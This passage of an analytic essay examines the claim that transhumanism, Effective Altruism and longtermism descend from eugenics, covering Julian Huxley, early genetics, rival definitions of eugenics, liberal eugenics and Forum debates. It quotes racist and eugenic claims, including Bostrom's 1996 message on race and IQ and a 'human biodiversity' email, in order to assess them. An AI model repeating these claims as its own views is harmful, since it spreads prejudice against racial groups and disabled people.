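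Dunér concludes that Huxley helped to shape transhumanism but wasn't its only founder, and that the broader trends behind it would probably have continued without him. Dunér accepts that the movement has ties to eugenic thought, but thinks that calling today's transhumanists heirs to eugenics risks overlooking the wider context. Dunér prefers the historian Nathaniel Comfort's term "eugenic impulse", the wish both to relieve suffering and to perfect human beings, which is also found in ordinary medicine. On this broader definition, the continuity with eugenics is easier to defend but less damaging, because it extends to many people who have nothing to do with the seven movements.

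### Effective Altruism's other parents

*Against TESCREALISM* disputes the later part of the claimed descent. The blogger traces Effective Altruism to MacAskill and Ord, and its broader ideas to Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues that people should give away far more of their money. The blogger says none of the three is a eugenicist. Singer is an awkward example, because disability activists have long attacked his view that parents may sometimes end the lives of severely disabled newborns. Still, his argument for giving to the poor didn't come from Huxley or the Extropians.

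Torres's best evidence for the descent concerns Ord, who co-wrote an article defending transhumanism with Bostrom and took a job at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute before Effective Altruism existed. One of the movement's founders was therefore already interested in transhumanism, so it didn't arrive later with a few newcomers. But a founder's earlier interests need not be the source of the movement he founds. The case for buying malaria nets, which came first, draws on Singer and not on Bostrom. Longtermism draws much more on Bostrom, starting with his estimate of how many people the future might hold. The descent Torres claims therefore reaches Effective Altruism only through Bostrom's influence.

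The blogger also complains that Torres treats "coming out of something" as transitive, so that eugenics infects one movement after another like a virus. By that reasoning, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too. The complaint conflates descent with the inheritance of traits or beliefs. Descent is transitive, since your grandmother's grandmother is your ancestor, but you need not inherit any particular trait or belief from her.

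Distant descent from eugenics is also very common. Julian Huxley, a leading eugenicist, ran UNESCO and tried to make his evolutionary vision its official philosophy, but UNESCO refused. UNESCO had a closer tie to him than the Extropians ever did, yet we can infer very little from that tie about what UNESCO does now.

The blogger adds that John Rawls supported eugenics, and asks whether we should therefore discount all his ideas and everything that stems from them. The post gives no source for the claim about Rawls, but there are better documented examples. The socialists Beatrice and Sidney Webb both advocated some form of eugenics, and Sidney Webb thought that a consistent eugenicist had to reject laissez-faire. We can still decide whether the state should pay pensions without knowing the Webbs' views on eugenics.

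### When an origin is evidence

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief true or false, good or bad, by its origin alone. But a belief's origin can still suggest which mistakes to look for. Scholars who edit ancient texts draw family trees of the manuscripts, and if an early copy contains a mistake, they have good reason to look for the same mistake in the copies that descend from it. Once they have read a later copy, they know whether the mistake is there, and the tree can only explain how it got there.

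In the same way, a link to eugenics is a reason to look for eugenic prejudices among transhumanists or longtermists, especially if they adopted assumptions without examining them. The link alone doesn't show that they hold those prejudices. Gebru and Torres do look for evidence of them, but their causal claim also requires that the movements inherited discriminatory attitudes from the eugenicists. Huxley is an unlikely source for Bostrom's message about race and intelligence, because by 1936, some sixty years earlier, he was arguing that most supposed racial traits were really cultural. Charles Murray's work on race and IQ is a much more likely source. Huxley is a more plausible source of prejudice against disabled people, because he kept his views about "genetically defective" people until he died.

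Genetics is a good test of whether ties to eugenics discredit a field, because its ties were much closer than the Extropians'. Aylward and colleagues recount that Arthur Balfour and Reginald Punnett, the first two presidents of the Genetical Society, both belonged to the main British eugenics society. Punnett ended an early genetics textbook by arguing that permanent progress comes from breeding rather than education. In *Eugenics and the Modern Synthesis, Part II*, Riskin (2026) describes Huxley as personifying the meeting of genetics, eugenics and the modern synthesis, the theory that combined genetics with natural selection. If descent through Huxley were enough to discredit transhumanism, it would also discredit much of modern evolutionary biology.

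The early geneticists also disagreed about eugenics, so their work in a field entangled with it doesn't show what any of them thought of it. William Bateson, who named genetics in 1905, sympathised with the eugenicists' aims but refused to join their society because he feared that an applied science would absorb a pure one. Haldane favoured a left-wing eugenics and accused many eugenicists of wanting to preserve economic inequality. Lionel Penrose held University College London's Galton Chair of Eugenics from 1945, but he disliked the word so much that he removed it from the title of his journal in 1954 and, by 1963, from the name of his department.

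Geneticists did adopt one serious mistake from the eugenicists. Many assumed that "feeblemindedness" was largely inherited, and some thought that a single recessive gene caused it. Punnett calculated that, if a single recessive gene was the cause, preventing everyone with the condition from reproducing would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years, to reduce it from 3 people in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. It would take so long because most copies of a rare recessive gene are in healthy carriers. Punnett concluded that eugenicists should find the carriers and restrict their reproduction too. The statistician R. A. Fisher replied in 1924 that people tend to marry within their social class, which concentrates the condition in fewer families and makes selection work faster.

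Both men assumed that the condition was mainly hereditary. Penrose tested this in a survey of patients at Colchester, published in 1938, and found a wide variety of causes, environmental as well as genetic. The connection with eugenics was a good reason to suspect the assumption, but it took Penrose's survey to show that it was wrong. Aylward and colleagues warn against concluding that better genetics simply defeated eugenics, since Fisher had used more sophisticated genetics to defend it.

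Critics could examine the TESCREAL movements in the same way, by naming an assumption inherited from the eugenicists and testing it. One candidate is the idea that a person's IQ is a good guide to how much they can contribute, given the scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism tried out. Torres could fairly add that geneticists have started to examine their past, as when the Genetics Society invited historians to do so in 2021, whereas More denies having this past. People who don't know where an assumption came from may be less likely to question it.

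### A family tree for the critics

The Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the essay *The Great Idolatry* gives Gebru and Torres's outlook its own acronym, "R9PRESENTATIONALism", for 23 terms from "Relational" to "Localist". The author traces this outlook to Catholic and royalist Anglican polemics against Calvinism. In this account, Romantic reactionaries took it up in the nineteenth century and anti-modern literary movements in the twentieth. It moved from the political right to the left after the Second World War and 1968, and took its present form among the environmental and anti-globalisation activists of the 1990s. The author adds that the critics may be unaware of this history.

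One commenter asked whether the post was satire, and another thought it read better as satire than as intellectual history, but the author was serious. When a reader who found it fascinating asked how to check it, the author admitted that it needed more sources and promised to give them in later posts. Torres's family tree is much easier to check because it names people, jobs and payments.

The commenter who thought the post read like satire also objected that Gebru and Torres don't oppose progress and technology as a whole. They accuse a particular group of using fantasies about progress for its own ends.

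In the comments, the author also gave an example against judging ideas by their origins. Richard Price, one of the two clergymen behind Bayes' theorem, was interested in it partly because he thought it proved God's existence. Rationalists now use the theorem to weigh evidence, and Price's motive gives the atheists among them no reason to stop.

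## Is what these movements defend today eugenics?

Even if Torres is wrong that these movements descend from eugenics, transhumanists and longtermists may still defend eugenics today, because people can arrive at eugenicist views without getting them from Huxley. Whether these movements defend it depends on what "eugenics" means, and people in this dispute use the word in three ways.

Some people reserve the word "eugenics" for state coercion, in which governments decide who may have children. Others apply it to any attempt to improve the traits people inherit. Disability scholars often use it to mean the ranking of human lives. Just Tech's *Disabling Intelligences*, an essay on a book by Rua Williams, describes eugenics as a project that created "a separation between worthy and unworthy life" by race, class, gender, sexuality and disability.

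### One couple, three definitions

Suppose a couple having IVF test their embryos and implant the one with the lowest predicted risk of heart disease. For their next child, they choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence. The table compares their choices with other cases.

| Case | State coercion? | Improving inherited traits? | Ranking lives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's forced sterilisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
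| American "better baby" contests of the early twentieth century | No | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing an embryo by disease risk | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Choosing an embryo by predicted intelligence | No | Yes | Depends on the parents' reasons |
| Ending the lives of some severely disabled newborns, as Singer would allow | No | Mostly not | Yes, according to his critics |
| Uploading a mind to a computer | No | No | Disputed |

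The coercion definition is too narrow. Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics*, by Torres, recounts how Galton's ideas inspired "better baby" and "fitter family" contests across the United States. Entry was voluntary, but historians readily call the contests eugenics. The heredity definition is too broad to be useful as a criticism, because it covers most marriages. One reader commented under Torres's article that you practise eugenics whenever you choose a smarter or better-looking partner, and on this definition the reader is arguably right.

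The ranking definition best explains what was wrong with both the sterilisations and the contests, but it is harder to apply because it depends on people's reasons. The couple can think heart disease is bad for whoever has it without thinking that people with heart disease are worth less. Many disability theorists reject that distinction. *Transhumanism is Eugenics for Educated White Liberals* (2023) draws on "crip theory", a branch of disability studies that treats disability as a form of human diversity worth preserving. It argues that transhumanists who see disability only as impairment devalue disabled people and would eliminate their culture, even if they never coerce anyone. The argument is more persuasive about deafness than about heart disease, because deaf people have their own languages and communities.

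Intelligence is a harder case. Parents are ranking people's lives if they think that clever people matter more or that the world needs fewer less clever people, but not if they only hope a clever child will have more opportunities.

### Does aiming beyond the species make it worse?

Torres calls transhumanism "eugenics on steroids", reasoning that it must count as eugenics because it is more ambitious than the eugenics that came before. In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres argues that earlier eugenicists wanted to perfect the human species or keep it from degenerating, while transhumanists want to transcend it altogether.

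This argument relies on the heredity definition, and even then it covers only part of transhumanism. Engineering embryos fits that definition. But Brennan describes transhumanism as using technology to give people such things as indefinitely long lives or a sense of echolocation, and someone who takes a drug to live to 200 hasn't changed what anyone inherits. An uploaded mind has no genes at all. A larger ambition also doesn't make transhumanism wrong in the way eugenics was. Forced sterilisation was wrong because of what it did to people, regardless of how much the eugenicists hoped to change the species.

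Torres has better evidence for an argument based on ranking. They report that Yudkowsky thinks it would probably be unethical to have biological children once digital posthumans exist. Anyone who believes this is judging which kinds of beings ought to be born, which is close to what the old eugenicists tried to decide. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres (2025) extends the charge to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accusing them of hiding a radical transhumanist agenda behind concern about AI safety. Torres may be right about what the two men hope for, but a reader can accept their case against building superintelligence without having any view about posthumans.

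Brennan wrote a reply to the eugenics charge for the *Asterisk* essay, cut it because it interrupted the flow, and posted it on their blog. The published essay indirectly answers the charge of ableism. Brennan points out that many disabled people, including people on ventilators and premature babies in intensive care, need technology to survive, and that Torres's call to halt innovation would be bad for them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks enthusiasm for technology is itself hostile to disabled people, but it doesn't address embryo selection, which affects whether disabled people are born rather than treating their disabilities.

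### The defence of liberal eugenics

Defenders of liberal eugenics argue that the old eugenics was wrong because the state forced people, and that nobody is forced when parents choose. They add that selecting one embryo over another harms no existing person, because the resulting child could not have been born any other way and so has no complaint. *Who Gets to Live in Techno-Utopia* (2024), a guest post on the blog *mathbabe*, compares the practice to the genetic screening of embryos that clinics already offer. We also let parents shape their children through schools and music lessons, and a defender can ask why genes should be different.

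The main objection is that people's free choices can together produce a result nobody chose. If most parents select for high exam scores, couples who refuse put their child at a disadvantage, and those who can't afford to select have no such choice. Torres writes in *Longtermism and Eugenics*, published in Truthdig, that the old and new versions of eugenics "are really not so different in practice". Oliver Dürr, in Seen and Unseen, asks who will decide what counts as an improvement and who will get to enjoy it.

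This is a serious objection to an unregulated market in embryo selection. But it also applies to private schools, and it shows that the practice might be unjust, not that it ranks lives.

Torres also argues that we shouldn't trust the assurances, because advocates of each new version of eugenics have promised that it would be unlike the last. History gives this some support. Truthdig recounts that sterilisation rates rose in Denmark and Norway after the Nazi occupation ended, that Sweden continued sterilisations until 1975, and that Japan sterilised more than 16,500 people without their consent under a law in force from 1948 to 1996. Democratic government evidently gave people little protection from these programmes. The line between allowing enhancement and requiring it can also move. Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who has written on enhancement with Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg,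 once argued that people should have to undergo "moral bioenhancement", biological changes to make them behave better.

### What prominent members have said

Definitions can't settle whether particular people hold the old prejudices. Torres collected much of the evidence on that question in a January 2023 Truthdig article, *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*.

Bostrom wrote his message to the Extropians in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old graduate student. He said he thought black people probably had a lower average IQ than people in general, though he might be wrong about the facts. He added that he did not dislike black people or think it fair to treat them badly. He used a racial slur to illustrate how he thought others would hear him. In his 2023 apology he called using the slur "repulsive". But he said the causes of group differences were outside his expertise,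 and left it to others to debate whether genes play any role.

Torres infers that Bostrom still believes what he wrote. That goes further than the apology, in which Bostrom declines to say whether the claim is true. Still, readers could expect a man apologising for a racist claim to say whether he now thinks it false.

Torres connects the message to Bostrom's 2002 article on existential risks, which lists "dysgenic pressures" among them. "Dysgenic" is the opposite of "eugenic", and Bostrom worried that if intellectually accomplished people kept having fewer children, humanity might become "a less brainy but more fertile species". The passage doesn't mention race. Torres finds a racial link in the fertility rates of the time, and in a 2017 chapter where Bostrom and Sandberg repeated the point about IQ and fertility, citing three papers from the 1970s and 1980s. One of the papers reported that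 "nonwhites average more children and lower test scores". The citation makes Torres's reading more plausible, but it is weak evidence of what Bostrom and Sandberg thought about race.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the most widely read Rationalist bloggers, wrote in a leaked email that "human biodiversity" was "probably partially correct", and begged the recipient never to tell anyone. The term refers to the view that human groups differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. He has also argued publicly that average genetic intelligence is falling because educated people have fewer children, though too slowly to be a catastrophe. He recommends no policy in either statement, but in the email he endorses, at least in part, a central belief of the old racist eugenics.

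Some of Torres's other examples are weaker. In 2012 Yudkowsky answered a request to design a eugenics programme with a ten-part scheme that included cash bonuses for parents of promising children, but Torres concedes that this was a fictional exercise. In a 2019 tweet about falling IQ scores in Norway, Yudkowsky treated dysgenic reproduction as an explanation worth considering, but rejected both it and immigration because the decline appeared within families.

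### The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

Effective altruists have argued about this evidence among themselves. One commenter on Brennan's essay accepted much of the charge, writing that transhumanists do want people to be born with better capacities, which is one thing people mean by "eugenics". The commenter said that mild views of this kind are common among analytic philosophers and horrify many people elsewhere in the humanities. The commenter added that some prominent effective altruists hold stronger views, and named Alexander and, at least in the past, Bostrom.

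Another reader answered case by case, arguing that Bostrom had set out to examine every risk to humanity and so should have spent some time even on implausible ones, such as demon-summoning. Singer's argument about newborns, the reader said, concerned the child's happiness and the effect on the parents, not the gene pool, and the disabilities he had in mind were mostly not hereditary. If eugenics is defined by heredity, this clears Singer of the charge. But it doesn't address the objection from disabled people that he ranks their lives, which is why Torres calls his view "eugenics of the darkest sort".

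The two readers also disagreed about Alexander's essay "Galton, Ehrlich, Buck". The first thought Alexander was somewhat sympathetic to influencing who has children, and "cagey" about it. The second, who admitted to skimming the essay, thought he was just unsure whether any large programme would be a good idea if genetic engineering weren't on the way.

A separate exchange shows how easily this evidence can be exaggerated. One commenter cited "a whole chapter" on selective breeding in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Others pointed out that the book has one paragraph on it, where Bostrom says that a large eugenics programme would face "major political and moral hurdles" and that newer technology would make it pointless. The rest of that section covers other ways to enhance the brain, including genetic selection. Bostrom was describing how superintelligence might come about, which doesn't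 mean he wanted it to happen that way.

The evolutionary psychologist Diana Fleischman instead accepted the word "eugenics". Her Forum post *Most People Endorse Some Form of Eugenics* opens with a German couple, a brother and sister, whom the state prevented from marrying and whose children it took away. She argues that people who support a ban on incest because of the risk to children already accept some eugenics. But many people support the ban for other reasons, such as protecting family members from abuse, so the example is weaker evidence for her title than she suggests. Fleischman uses a broad definition to make eugenics look ordinary, and Torres uses one to make transhumanism look sinister, but neither conclusion follows from the definition alone.

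Later, a Forum user warned that a British anti-fascist organisation had identified Fleischman as a part-time podcast host for *Aporia*, a magazine that the user described as run by far-right activists who play down their views on race. The user said this didn't refute her post, and cautiously favoured genetic enhancement in the long run, but worried about how little could separate well-meaning provocateurs from far-right activists among people who promote enhancement. Another user replied that the *Aporia* article of hers that the investigation mentioned appeared to be the Forum post under its original title, so it shouldn't count as further evidence against her.

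### From some members to seven movements

These examples show that Torres did not invent the problem, but they are much weaker evidence of how common such views are. Torres writes that once you start looking for instances "they begin to appear everywhere", but searching for instances can't show what share of a movement they represent. Most of the examples come from the Extropians of the 1990s and from Rationalist and effective altruist circles, and none of the people quoted is a cosmist.

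Torres accepts that some effective altruists and longtermists don't hold these views, but claims in Truthdig that influential and respected members express, promote "or at least tolerate" them. There is better evidence that they tolerate these views than that they express or promote them. Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster, has defended Charles Murray's work and said that racial groups can be expected to differ in average IQ for biological reasons. MacAskill, Ord, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all went on his podcast afterwards, and Harris wrote an endorsement for MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. This suggests that such views did little to damage Harris's standing in these circles, though it doesn't show that MacAskill believes in racial differences in intelligence.

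Not everyone in these movements has tolerated such views. *Who Gets to Live in Techno-Utopia* describes a prediction-markets conference, run by the forecasting company Manifold, at which the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly spoke on liberal eugenics. The organisers also invited Richard Hanania, a commentator whom Torres calls far-right. Hanania attended and promoted his book but did not give his planned talk, and some people stayed away in protest. Even on the Extropians' list, some members objected to Bostrom's message. The movement therefore doesn't take these views for granted, though some of its members keep inviting speakers associated with them.

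An emphasis on intelligence is probably more typical of these movements than any view about race. Zoe Cremer, a critic of Effective Altruism, reports that surveys of its members sometimes ask for their IQ, and that members treat the cleverest among them as better judges of the truth. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres trace this "obsession with IQ" to first-wave eugenicists. But universities prize intelligence too. Prizing it becomes eugenic, in the morally important sense, when people infer from intelligence whose lives are worth more or who should be born.

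### Are these attitudes widespread in AGI research?

Gebru and Torres call the discriminatory attitudes of the first wave "pervasive" in the TESCREAL community, and DAIR's summary calls them "widespread within the movement to build AGI". The second claim needs evidence about the people who build these systems, but Bostrom and Singer are philosophers, Alexander is a psychiatrist and Fleischman is a psychologist. They may have considerable influence on the laboratories, but an engineer who has read *Superintelligence* needn't share Bostrom's opinions about race and may not know them.

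Gebru and Torres concede that not everyone working on AGI subscribes to these ideologies, which also makes the claim about attitudes harder to support. If many people building AGI don't subscribe to them, the prejudices of the ideologies' leaders are a poor guide to those people's attitudes.

Gebru and Torres also argue that the environmental damage and unsafe outputs of these systems harm marginalised groups most. That would be a good reason to object even if none of the engineers were prejudiced, so it can't establish that they are. Silva and Oduro documented that few AI safety papers mention race, which is evidence of neglect, but neglect has many possible causes. A survey of attitudes at the AGI companies could test the claim of prejudice directly if software engineers who work on something else were asked the same questions. If the two groups gave similar answers, any prejudice would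 be a problem of the wider industry, and the history of the seven movements wouldn't explain it.
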